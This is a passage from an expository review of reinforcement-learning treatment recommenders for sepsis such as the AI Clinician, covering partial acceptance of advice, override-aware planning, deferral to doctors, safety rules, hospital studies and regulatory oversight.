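Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025), in *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of how following only some of a policy's recommendations can do harm. Someone makes two decisions, and the usual action earns 1 each time, for a total of 2. The recommended plan earns only 0.5 at first but leads to a state where the next recommended action earns 2.5, for a total of 3. A person who takes the first recommendation and then returns to the usual action earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which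 is worse than ignoring both recommendations. In sepsis, a doctor might cut the fluid at noon as advised, then at four o'clock refuse the noradrenaline meant to make up for it.

Suppose people accept each recommendation with probability $c$, and those who refuse the first one carry on as usual. The expected total is

$$c\,(1.5+1.5c)+(1-c)\times 2=2-0.5c+1.5c^2$$

If $c$ is below one third, people are worse off with the advice than without it. If $c$ is one half, they get an eighth of the benefit of following the whole plan.

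Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give a more extreme example, in which the learned policy leads to a state that the decision-maker would normally avoid and handles badly. They suggest that in medicine this could be the state after a new treatment. The decision-maker earns 0.50 without advice, 0.55 by always following it, and only 0.275 by following it half the time. They have to follow it more than 95% of the time to do better than without advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that such losses can be arbitrarily large. When they change the reward in one state, following the advice half the time earns 0.775, more than either policy alone, which can only happen when neither policy is optimal.

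These examples are constructed, and they don't measure the size of the effect in sepsis. But they show that a ward that follows half the advice may get no benefit.

### How much of the benefit might reach patients

The think-aloud study of 24 clinicians gives a very rough idea of how far advice changes decisions. Concordance with the retrained AI Clinician was 33% without advice and 42% with it. The share of decisions that would have differed but now follow the advice is therefore

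$$\frac{42-33}{100-33}\approx 13\%$$

If the benefit is proportional to this share, patients get about 13% of it. Komorowski and colleagues estimated an advantage of 27.6 points, which corresponds to about 14 more survivors per hundred patients. With 13% of that benefit, there would be fewer than two more survivors per hundred.

This calculation rests on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. It treats decisions as separate, which the two examples above show can be badly wrong. It assumes that the advice didn't lead anyone who would have agreed with the system unaided to choose differently. It also assumes that the decisions doctors changed were worth as much as the ones they didn't. Some clinicians in the study gave way because they thought the choice hardly mattered, and if they were right, the changed decisions were worth less than average. On the other hand, the calculation doesn't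 count doctors who moved only part of the way toward the recommendation.

The sample is also tiny, with 24 decisions made without advice and 72 with it. A rough 95% interval for the nine-point rise runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 30, so the true share could be zero or nearly half.

A better approach would be to put the mixture itself into off-policy evaluation. If doctors who refuse the advice behave as they did in the records, and acceptance has the same probability $c$ everywhere, each fraction in a past patient's weight becomes

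$$\frac{m(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=(1-c)+c\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[a_t=r_t]}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

When doctors choose the advised treatment one time in five, assuming full compliance gives multipliers of about 5 for a match and 0.002 for a mismatch. With $c$ at 0.4, they become 2.6 and 0.6. Far more patients then keep enough weight to contribute usefully to the estimate, so it should be more reliable as well as more realistic, though it will usually show a smaller benefit.

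### Good overrides and bad ones

We have assumed so far that doctors accept or refuse recommendations regardless of their quality. If they mostly refuse the bad ones, the mixture of their decisions and the policy's can be much better than the policy alone.

Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations that differ from what doctors would have done. Following a good one gains 2 points and following a bad one loses 10. Doctors follow 60% of the good ones and 17% of the bad ones. The 17% comes from the London simulation, where doctors would have let through that share of the unsafe doses the researchers had made up. The other numbers are invented.

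If 80 recommendations are good and 20 are bad, following all of them gains 160 and loses 200, a total of −40. Doctors who can override the policy follow 60% of the good recommendations and 17% of the bad ones, so they gain 96 and lose 34, a total of +62. The last column shows the result if doctors followed the same number of recommendations but picked them at random.

| Recommendations | Doctors follow all | Doctors override selectively | Doctors override at random |
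|---|---|---|---|
| 80 good, 20 bad | −40 | +62 | −21 |
| 95 good, 5 bad | +140 | +106 | +81 |

With these numbers, a hospital does better with selective override than with full compliance if more than about nine in 100 of the policy's recommendations are bad. Below that rate, full compliance is better.

Overrides improve the poor policy's score only because doctors can tell good advice from bad. If doctors followed half of the bad recommendations because the errors were subtler than those in the simulation, the policy would score −4 instead of +62. A hospital can't determine the number of bad recommendations from an off-policy score, because a policy with a high average may still recommend a few disastrous doses.

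Doctors can also override well by using information that $c(s,r)$ doesn't include, since two patients in the same recorded state may look quite different at the bedside. If doctors accept the advice mainly for the patient it suits, those who get the recommended treatment do better than $q(s,r)$ predicts. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) notes that, with such extra information, people can outperform even a rule learned from perfect experiments.

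Evidence from outside medicine suggests that both effects occur. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time and profitability fell by 5.8%. But overrides raised profits on products whose sales were growing, perhaps because the tool had little past data on them. The equivalent in intensive care would be a patient unlike most of those in the records.

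### Taking the fluid and leaving the vasopressor

Adding up good and bad recommendations doesn't account for partial acceptance, because the patient then gets neither the system's plan nor the doctor's. Partial acceptance was common among the negotiators in the think-aloud study.

Suppose a cautious doctor cuts the fluid for the woman with pneumonia, as advised, but leaves the noradrenaline unchanged. The table adds made-up scores for the two combinations that nobody recommended.

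| | Noradrenaline 0.10 | Noradrenaline 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid 100 ml/h | 58 (usual treatment) | 55 |
| Fluid 25 ml/h | 54 | 61 (recommended) |

The cautious compromise, accepting only the fluid change, is the worst of the four options because the patient loses the fluid that was supporting her blood pressure and gets nothing in its place. If 40% of doctors accept the whole recommendation, 30% accept only the fluid change and 30% change nothing, the harm from partial acceptance cancels the benefit from full acceptance, and the average gain is 0.4 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = 0.

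This can happen only because the two drugs interact. If their effects on the score added up, the best plan would contain the best dose of each, and taking one of those doses alone could never be worse than taking neither. Fluid and vasopressors partly substitute for each other, which is a good reason to expect an interaction.

The policy's published score doesn't measure the effect of following only half of a recommendation. Off-policy evaluation gives almost no weight to past patients who got the reduced fluid without the extra noradrenaline, because their treatment didn't match the policy. The system may have a Q-value for that combination, if doctors in the records used it often enough, but doesn't display the value. The Q-value is also calculated on the assumption that the doctor will follow the policy from the next block onwards, and a doctor who has just refused half of a recommendation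 may not.

Hüyük and Doshi-Velez propose a way to find recommendations that depend on each other. Their "strategic link score" is the drop in the probability that a planner would choose one action if a later action were no longer available. In their two-step example, the planner would accept the poor first reward only for the chance of the large second one, so removing the second action lowers the probability from 1 to 0 and gives a score of 1. A system could present linked recommendations to be accepted or rejected together, and let people choose freely among the others. In their experiments, this improved results on average and in the worst case. The score links decisions made at different times. For two drugs given together, a developer could instead compare the cells of the grid and warn doctors when following only one of the two recommendations scores worse than following neither.

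### What overrides do to the next version of the policy

A hospital that installs such a system will probably want to retrain it later on its own patients' records. By then, those records will include the doctors' overrides, which can make the system's bad advice look good.

Suppose 100 patients are in the same recorded state, but 30 of them have weak hearts, which the system has no data on. The recommended treatment saves 50% of the patients with weak hearts and 90% of the others, so giving it to everyone would save 78 patients. Doctors with an ultrasound machine recognise 25 of the 30 weak hearts and give those patients a different treatment, which saves 60% of them.

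In the new records, 87% of the 75 patients who got the recommended treatment survived, compared with 60% of the 25 whose doctors overrode it. Those 25 had weak hearts, and the override raised their chance of survival from 50% to 60%. A program without data on which patients have weak hearts will overestimate how well the recommended treatment works and wrongly rate overrides as dangerous. If the hospital then discourages overrides, more patients with weak hearts will die.

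The original records have the same kind of flaw, because doctors have always used information that nobody entered. Deployment adds to the flaw, because the system now recommends one treatment in each state, and doctors depart from it for reasons that aren't in its data.

A different problem arises when doctors accept too many recommendations. The AI Clinician doesn't recommend treatments that doctors almost never gave, which Komorowski and colleagues present as a safety feature. But if doctors follow its advice for years, the alternatives will become rare in the records, and a version retrained on those records may be unable to recommend them even if they were better.

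Doctors' own learning can go wrong too. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision-maker sees how accurate a machine was only after choosing to act. Even a rational person may then overrule a good machine forever. For example, a doctor who always refuses to reduce fluids never finds out how patients do with less.

Acceptance is also hard to measure from such records, because a treatment that matches the recommendation doesn't show that the advice influenced the doctor unless someone recorded what the doctor planned to do before seeing it.

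### Recommendations that allow for overrides

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's remedy is to let the program plan for a doctor who will accept only some of its advice. With acceptance probability $\theta$, the value of a state becomes

$$V(s)=\max_r\Big\{\theta\,Q(s,r)+(1-\theta)\sum_a \pi_{\text{doctors}}(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big\}$$

The program still recommends the treatment with the highest Q-value, but the Q-values now account for later overrides. A plan that works only if the doctor accepts the next three recommendations gets a lower Q-value, while a treatment that works well with the doctor's usual habits keeps its value. In the two-step example, the program would recommend the ambitious plan if doctors accept its advice more than a third of the time, and the usual action if they accept it less often. Mixing the doctors' habits into the transition probabilities and rewards turns this into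 a standard problem, so the calculation is no harder than the ordinary one.

If the patient model and the estimates of the doctors' habits and acceptance rate are all correct, this advice can't leave patients worse off than they would be without it. When the acceptance rate is uncertain, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that planning for the lowest plausible rate gives the best guarantee.

In a simulated dosing problem with five levels of illness and three doses of a drug, the benefit of accounting for overrides depended heavily on what the prescriber would have done without advice. If the prescriber would always have given the low dose, ignoring overrides lost up to 6.52% of the achievable return, and the ordinary policy was the best advice only when the prescriber accepted at least 82% of recommendations. The loss was at most 0.97% if the prescriber would always have given the medium dose,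 and there was almost none if it would always have been the high dose. Doctors' usual prescribing habits must therefore be known before anyone can tell whether the correction matters.

The basic method has two weaknesses when applied to sepsis. It assumes that a doctor who refuses the advice does what she would have done without it. But in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues with 228 physicians, the advice also shifted choices that didn't follow it. The method also assumes that the model of the patient is correct, so it protects against doctors ignoring good advice but doesn't count the benefit of their refusing bad advice.

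Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend the method to acceptance rates that vary with the state and the treatment, since doctors are more likely to accept a dose close to the one they would have chosen. They leave acceptance that changes over time for future work. Two papers study related problems in which patients, rather than doctors, may not follow the advice. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) chooses hepatitis C treatments using each patient's predicted adherence to each option. In *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), today's recommendation affects whether the patient will follow tomorrow's, because too many demands wear people out. Doctors who see a bad recommendation may similarly stop reading later ones.

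### Offering several treatments of nearly equal value

Another approach is to give doctors a choice that does little harm whichever way they choose. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, trained a "set-valued" policy, which recommends every treatment that comes close to the best one. A treatment $a$ gets into the set for state $s$ if

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ge(1-\zeta)\,V^*(s)$$

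where $V^*(s)$ is the value of following the best policy throughout and $\zeta$ is the loss one is willing to tolerate. With $\zeta$ at 0.05, the woman's best score of 61 sets a threshold of 57.95, and the runner-up at 58 would just pass.

$Q^{\pi}$ assumes the doctor will pick the worst treatment in the set at every later step. Ordinary Q-values assume perfect choices later, so they would let small losses accumulate. If each of 14 decisions lost 5% of the remaining value, less than half would be left. Assuming the worst later choices would lower the runner-up's score, so it might not pass.

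Tang and colleagues applied the method to records of 20,940 patients with sepsis. On a critical-care physician's advice, they replaced the AI Clinician's small fluid levels with more practical ones, such as 500 ml to a litre. With a tolerance of 5%, half of the patient states had more than one recommended treatment. Using two versions of off-policy evaluation, they estimated the value of the set-valued policy at 84.3 and 89.7, compared with 91.6 and 92.2 for the single best treatment and 73.1 for the clinicians. By these estimates, letting clinicians choose among the recommended treatments lowers the value by 3% to 8% relative to the single best treatment.

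Some of the sets are hard to believe. In some states, the method treated very high doses of both drugs as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that either choice led to similar outcomes. Another possible explanation is that doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, which commonly distorts such comparisons. A doctor who was shown these two options as near equals would probably stop using the system.

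The value of a set also depends on how doctors choose from it. In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) model this with a "choice function", the probability that a clinician picks each treatment in the set. One version assumes that clinicians choose at random, and another that they keep their old preferences among the treatments on offer. If the woman's set contains treatments with values of 61 and 58, choosing at random gives an average value of 59.5. Under the second assumption, if doctors used to choose the lower-valued treatment three times as often as the other, the average is 58.75.

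Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues tried this on 18,538 cycles of fertility treatment, where the sets tended to leave out the highest hormone doses, and on 32,480 accident records, where the decision was whether to give a massive transfusion. In the accident data, all the methods scored about the same as the clinicians. Both tests covered single decisions, and no clinician saw any of the sets, so how clinicians would actually choose from them remains unknown.

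Straitouri and colleagues had people play the wildfire game with sets of many different sizes and kept the size that gave the best results, rather than guessing. Testing many set sizes on patients would be hard to justify.

### Deciding when to leave the doctor alone

A system can also withhold advice that is unlikely to help. In "learning to defer", a program decides whether to answer each case itself or hand it to an expert, usually with a penalty for using the expert's time. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the standard version, which minimises the average error plus that penalty over separate cases.

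Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, adapted the idea to a series of decisions. Their program compares the value of using the learned policy now with the value of handing over now. In both cases, it assumes that a mixture of the two will make the later decisions. It repeats the comparison under many plausible versions of the transition probabilities and defers if handing over wins often enough, after subtracting its cost $k$:

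$$P\big(V_{\text{policy now}}<V_{\text{expert now}}-k\big)>\tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets the tolerable risk of a worse outcome. Because the values include later rewards, the program can hand over to the doctor before a patient deteriorates.

| Test | Learned policy alone | Expert policy alone | Deferring when it helps | Share of decisions handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented problem | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% |
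| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV records, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV records, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The combination of learned policy and expert scored much higher than the learned policy alone in every case. It also scored higher than the expert alone, though in the first HIV case the difference is within the margin of error. But the "experts" were policies too, such as a program trained on the diabetes simulator or a drug regimen from a guideline, and the learned policies were often poor. Joshi and colleagues also assume that the expert takes over only when asked, whereas a doctor on a ward can override any recommendation.

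Another way to decide when the program should defer to the doctor is to reward it for deferring. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (2020), on antibiotics, does this by giving the program, whenever it defers, the reward for the doctor's own prescription plus a small bonus. The program then learns to recommend a treatment mainly when the doctor is likely to be wrong. Once it deferred more than 40% of decisions, its advantage over doctors on the remaining ones grew. Doctors might also be more willing to read recommendations if they received fewer of them. However, this method requires knowing how each treatment would have turned out, which sepsis records don't show.

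Other methods try to use information the doctor has that is missing from the records. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) combines deferral with a policy that allows for a range of errors caused by missing information. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* treats the doctor's intended treatment as a clue to the patient's condition. Its rule follows the doctor up to some point, then switches to an algorithm that takes those earlier intentions into account. If the estimates behind it are right, the best such rule does at least as well as the doctor, because never switching is one of the options.

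A recommended dose can pull a doctor's choice towards it even when the doctor rejects it, and withholding the recommendation also avoids this. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) studies programs that learn when to show people information, in experiments on classifying images and emails. The learned policy helped more when people followed the advice, so the choice of when to show advice also depends on how people respond to it.

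How clinicians respond to treatment recommendations for sepsis is mostly unknown. The AI Clinician uses 750 patient states, but the think-aloud study covered only four patients. Developers could use that study to estimate an overall acceptance rate, with a wide margin of error, but not how acceptance varies with the patient and the dose.

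## What is known from real patients, and what safeguards follow?

In the sepsis experiments described so far, no patient received the dose a doctor chose. On a ward, doctors might follow advice less because a mistake could kill someone, or more because they are busy. The AI Clinician's developers planned to observe this in British hospitals but don't appear to have published any results. For insulin, published acceptance rates from real wards are far higher than any in the sepsis studies.

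### Two hospital studies of the AI Clinician

The team planned a trial in UK hospitals from the start, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. It began with a study in "shadow mode", in which the program calculates doses from real patients' records but the doctors on duty don't see those doses. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes the plan, which an ethics committee approved in January 2022. The researchers would compare the system's doses with the doses doctors gave in two groups of hospitals, and later show the recommendations to clinicians.

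A second study, XP2, would put the system on bedside computers in four London intensive care units. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry, gives a target of 64 participants and describes the study as preparation for a large randomised trial. It also describes the shadow-mode work in the past tense, saying that the researchers presented batches of patient data to off-duty clinicians, so at least some of that work probably took place.

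The XP2 researchers planned to ask doctors whether each recommended dose seemed appropriate, too high or too low, whether they would change their prescription because of it, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it. Festor and colleagues had asked the question about intervening in their simulation, so XP2 could have shown whether doctors answer differently at a real patient's bedside. But a yes or no answer about changing the prescription doesn't show how much the dose changed, and the researchers didn't plan to record the dose each doctor would have chosen before seeing the advice. The study was also open only to senior registrars, fellows and consultants, so it excluded the junior doctors who might need the most protection.

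XP2 was due to run from February to June 2023. The copy of its record in *AI Clinician XP2* gives its status as unknown and the last update as 28 February 2023, the planned start date. DecenTrialz's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* also gives the shadow-mode study's status as unknown. This status often means only that nobody has updated the record, so it doesn't show that the team abandoned either study.

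### Insulin doses on real wards

Reinforcement learning has been used in patients with diabetes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, trained a system on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. One part of the system predicts how a patient's blood sugar will respond to insulin, and another learns a dosing policy by trying doses and seeing the predicted response. The policy also learns to imitate clinicians' past doses, which keeps its own doses within a range familiar to clinicians.

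The researchers first compared the system with 15 physicians on 40 patients' records. Its doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate physicians and 0.95 for senior physicians.

The researchers then used the system to treat 16 patients, whose average blood sugar fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol per litre with no severe low-sugar episodes. The trial had no comparison group, and blood sugar often falls in hospital as doctors adjust the insulin, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the system. The fall also doesn't show how often doctors changed the recommended doses.

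*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports a larger randomised trial of another insulin system. Patients whose doses came from the system did no worse than those whose doses came from endocrinologists. Physicians adopted 98.9% of the system's recommendations and rated their satisfaction at 4.1 out of 5, according to AJMC (2025). But the system may not use reinforcement learning, since Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, describe it only as machine learning from health records.

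*Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart* reports similar behaviour with another decision-support program, also not described as reinforcement learning. Physicians followed 94.2% of its dose suggestions. Nurses accepted 99.5% of suggestions for long-acting background insulin but 85.0% for mealtime insulin. When staff changed a mealtime dose, they typically lowered it, by a median of two units.

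The 98.9% acceptance rate for insulin doses is a poor guide to what to expect in sepsis. Doctors broadly agree on what blood sugar should be, and they can see within hours whether a dose was right. A program that imitates clinicians will also often recommend what the doctor would have prescribed anyway, so much of the acceptance may not reflect any influence on the doctor's decision. And a doctor in a trial of a dosing system has a reason to use its doses unless something looks wrong. The insulin results show that doctors will hand over most routine dosing when they can check it easily, but not that they would catch a bad dose, because near-total acceptance could result from either an excellent system or inattentive staff.

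Few other results come from real use. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describes the field as having many policies but little evidence about using them. VentPilot, a new system for setting ventilators, is typical. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that patients whose care resembled VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more days free of the ventilator in one group of 283 patients and 3.1 more in another of 1,011. Nobody had assigned those patients to follow its advice, so the difference may arise because patients who are easy to treat are more likely to get the treatment a program recommends. For sepsis, the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* advises treating most such recommendations as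 hypotheses until prospective studies have tested their safety.

### Safety rules and penalties

Developers can forbid the worst doses before a system reaches a ward. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) reports that a safety researcher working on the AI Clinician identified its lack of fixed rules against obviously dangerous decisions as a hazard. Clinicians on the project then defined four such decisions, and Festor and colleagues (2022) counted how often they occurred in 984,269 data points from hospital records. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

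| Patient's condition | Dangerous treatment | How often clinicians gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 53.7% of 29,089 |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 mcg/kg/min | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure | No fluid | About 54% of 661 |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 37.4% of 9,409 |

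In total, clinicians broke a rule at 21,489 data points (2.2%) and the original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. The system broke three of the rules less often than clinicians, and the two did not differ significantly on the rule about giving no fluid.

The researchers then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision in the records. The new version broke the rules at 18,929 data points, 12% fewer than clinicians but only 6% fewer than the original system. It still made a recommendation its developers consider dangerous about once every 52 decisions.

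(The clinicians' four counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the published total. Some decisions may have broken two rules, but a slip in the addition seems more likely. With the higher total, the retrained system would have 16% fewer violations than clinicians.)

A penalty leaves so many violations partly because the program can trade it against other rewards. If $f(s,a)$ is the share of past uses of treatment $a$ in state $s$ that broke a rule, then, ignoring effects on later decisions, the new score is roughly

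$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)\approx Q(s,a)-30\,f(s,a)$$

The woman with pneumonia has a top-scoring treatment at 61 and a runner-up at 58. If the runner-up never broke a rule, the penalty would change her recommendation only if the top treatment had broken one in more than 10% of its past uses in her state. If the gap were 15 points, the top treatment would need to have broken a rule in more than 50% of those uses. The system gives everyone in a state the same dose, so a patient whose pressure is 52 can get a treatment that was safe for most of the others.

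For this reason, Zhao argues that developers shouldn't represent absolute clinical prohibitions only as large penalties. A better design would check every recommendation against the rules just before it appears, and replace or withhold any that break them. This would block every violation detectable from the recorded measurements, without retraining.

Even a perfect check would miss most bad doses, though. The woman's arterial pressure is 58, so none of the four rules applies to her, and a recommendation to raise her noradrenaline from 0.10 to 0.90 would pass. The conditions in the table cover at most 16% of the data points, and the rules allow any dose at the rest. Festor and colleagues mention other hazards they didn't include, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

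The system recommends these particular treatments slightly less often than clinicians chose them, but that doesn't show it is safer, because some of the clinicians' violations were good decisions. Patients whose low blood pressure was left untreated tended to be less ill by other measures, and some clinicians may have decided that the patient could tolerate it. Other patients were probably dying, although the researchers had tried to exclude them, and a few, such as those with certain brain haemorrhages, needed unusually high blood pressure.

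The estimated benefits are not reassuring either. Off-policy evaluation gave the original system a score of 99.5, the retrained one 90 and clinicians 0. If 100 means that every patient survives, as in the original study, 99.5 is not a believable prediction for people with sepsis. Festor and colleagues note that the new score includes the penalties, which accounts for part of the drop to 90.

### Running the system unseen

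Shadow mode can reveal faults that old records can't. For example, a laboratory result may arrive three hours late, or a hospital may not record a measurement that the program needs. The XP2 team planned to log missing data, delays and crashes for this reason. Shadow mode also shows how often the ward's doctors match the system's advice without seeing it, which provides a baseline for later match rates.

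A silent period has to be long to measure how often rare errors occur. If reviewers find no dangerous doses among $n$ independent recommendations, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 is dangerous, they would have to review about 3,000 without finding any. The AI Clinician makes six recommendations a day for each patient, so 3,000 recommendations would take 500 patient-days, and more in practice because successive recommendations for the same patient resemble each other. Somebody also has to judge all 3,000, and intensive-care doctors often disagree about doses.

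Shadow mode can't test how doctors respond to the system's advice, because they don't see it. It also can't properly test the system's later recommendations. Once doctors follow the advice, patients may reach states that were rare under usual care, and Zhao points out that a model can be accurate before this happens and unreliable afterwards.

### Senior cover and training

Festor and colleagues suggested that juniors use a system only when they can reach a senior doctor. The benefit would come mainly from having two people look at a dose, since seniors in the simulation were hardly better than juniors at stopping unsafe ones. But the two doctors' judgments are not fully independent if both have seen the same recommendation. A hospital could get more from the second opinion by having the senior doctor name a dose before hearing the system's.

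Senior clinicians are also least available at night. If the system makes six recommendations a day for each of a junior's ten patients, and the junior queries a third of them, the senior gets 20 extra questions a day. With that many calls, the senior might start approving doses by phone.

Training users is a less expensive safeguard, but no sepsis experiment has compared trained and untrained users. In the language-model trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores even after training. The trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether training reduced the harm.

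General warnings that AI makes mistakes are probably less useful than facts about a particular system. An hour of teaching could correct the misunderstandings that came up in the 2023 think-aloud study, such as the belief that the AI Clinician copies average doctors. It could also cover the data the system lacks, such as heart ultrasounds. Festor and colleagues (2025) consider critical judgement essential while the right dose is unknown, but nobody knows how to teach that judgement.

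### Flagging complex cases

In Sivaraman and colleagues' 2026 results, the model seemed to lose its advantage over clinicians in complex cases. A hospital might therefore use the system freely for ordinary patients and warn doctors when a case is complex.

Doctors may be most open to AI advice where it is least reliable. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians discussed where AI might help with a sepsis patient. They were sceptical about using it for routine steps such as the first dose of fluid. They were more receptive for harder decisions, such as later fluids and the choice of vasopressor, often on condition that they trusted the data. Five people are too few to generalise from, but the intensive-care fellows in the study of reasoning cues had similar preferences.

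A warning would have to overcome that, and no sepsis study has tested one. The warning would also need a good definition of complexity, because severe organ failure, the obvious candidate, barely affected the model's advantage.

*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a different way to limit advice. Its program searches the records for groups of similar patients with low blood pressure whom doctors treated differently. It makes recommendations only for those groups and otherwise leaves doctors to their usual practice. From 102,844 hourly time points, it found just 19 such groups. Experts can read all 19 recommendations in an afternoon, but they could not read through a policy that varies continuously with 123 measurements.

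The inspection found some doubtful recommendations. For two groups with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three versions of the policy recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest the records showed little benefit from treating these patients because they were so ill. For two other groups, the policy recommended fluid and vasopressors together, although the patients had already received large amounts of one or both. Statistical scores alone would not have revealed these recommendations, since all three versions scored better than current practice.

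Keeping the program this simple means leaving out doses, which doctors in the sepsis experiments found hardest to decide. The program recommends only fluid, vasopressor, both or neither. Experts who inspect the policy also rely on the judgement it is supposed to improve, so they may remove good but unfamiliar recommendations along with bad ones.

### Recording what doctors do with the advice

Most of these safeguards need someone to notice when they fail. A log that records only "accepted" or "rejected" would not show partial acceptance. A more useful log would record the dose the doctor intended, the recommended dose, the dose ordered and the dose the pump delivered after any adjustment by a nurse.

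The insulin study shows that such records are practical and informative. When staff changed mealtime doses, they mostly lowered them, and a developer could investigate this pattern as a possible bias in the program. Four of the five changes to background insulin came on the first day, perhaps because the program had the least data about the patient then.

In sepsis, recording the intended dose is the difficult part because it takes time, and doctors who do it every four hours may start to enter whatever is quickest. But it might also protect patients, as committing to a dose first may have done in the simulation. To limit the burden, a hospital could ask doctors to record it for a random tenth of decisions, which would be enough to estimate the advice's influence.

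If the override rate fell from 30% to 5% over a year, the advice might have improved, or doctors might have stopped reading it carefully. To find out which, someone would have to review a sample of the accepted doses as well as the rejected ones.

### A ladder of evidence

Zhao arranges the evidence a healthcare system needs into six stages, each depending on the ones before it. The table applies these stages to the AI Clinician.

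| Stage | Question | Evidence for the AI Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem, as defined, match the clinical one? | Clinicians objected to the four-hour steps and tiny fluid doses |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Rare treatments left out, but no data on what doctors saw at the bedside |
| Estimation | Does the policy score better than current care? | A higher score, which critics dispute |
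| Stress testing | Does it hold up when conditions change? | Records from other hospitals and four safety rules |
| Prospective study | Does it help in real use? | Two planned hospital studies, apparently unpublished |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | None |

In the prospective stage, Zhao recommends moving from simulation and silent running to limited use, then to controlled trials where the risk warrants them. The evaluation should then cover the joint policy of clinicians and system, including how the advice appears, how long doctors take to respond and how they override it. After launch, the hospital should monitor outcomes and overrides, and review or withdraw the system if conditions change. Festor and colleagues (2022) similarly note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed assessing such software throughout its life, not just before sale.

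Zhao also wants every study to carry an "evidence card" that names the highest stage it has reached, which would stop readers from mistaking a good score on old records for a clinical result. The diabetes system that treated 16 patients has reached a later stage than the better-known AI Clinician.

The ladder sets no thresholds, such as how many silent recommendations are enough or what change in overrides should lead a hospital to switch the system off. It is a proposal from a narrative review, and nobody has shown that systems that complete its stages are safer. Its order seems sensible mainly because each stage is cheaper and less dangerous than the next. Experiments with doctors don't have to follow this order, because researchers can run them before the policy is finished, as Festor and colleagues did with invented doses. A developer who learned early that doctors ignore four-hour fluid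 doses of 75 ml could change the design before collecting any of the later evidence.

### Does a doctor in the loop satisfy the law?

The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which would probably include software for dosing vasopressors. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for human decisions. The EU has postponed these duties.

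Under US law, software that advises doctors can fall outside the definition of a medical device, and so avoid FDA review, only if it meets several conditions. One is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In its 2022 guidance on decision support, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely in urgent decisions, when there is little time to consider other information. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but the condition about independent review is in the statute, so guidance can't remove it.

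An intensive-care doctor arguably provides the oversight the EU requires. Doctors in the experiments were free to disregard the advice and often did. They stopped most of the extreme doses, negotiated over ordinary ones, and used bedside information that the system lacked. Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee. No human overseer catches every error, and a rule that required this would also exclude the senior doctors and pharmacists who check prescriptions now.

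However, the article's stated purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, so the freedom to override isn't enough if doctors don't use it when it matters. Unsafe advice still appeared to affect what doctors prescribed in the simulation, and knowing that errors were possible did not fully protect the trained physicians in the language-model trial. It is also hard to claim that doctors could interpret the AI Clinician's output correctly when its explanations weren't about the dose.

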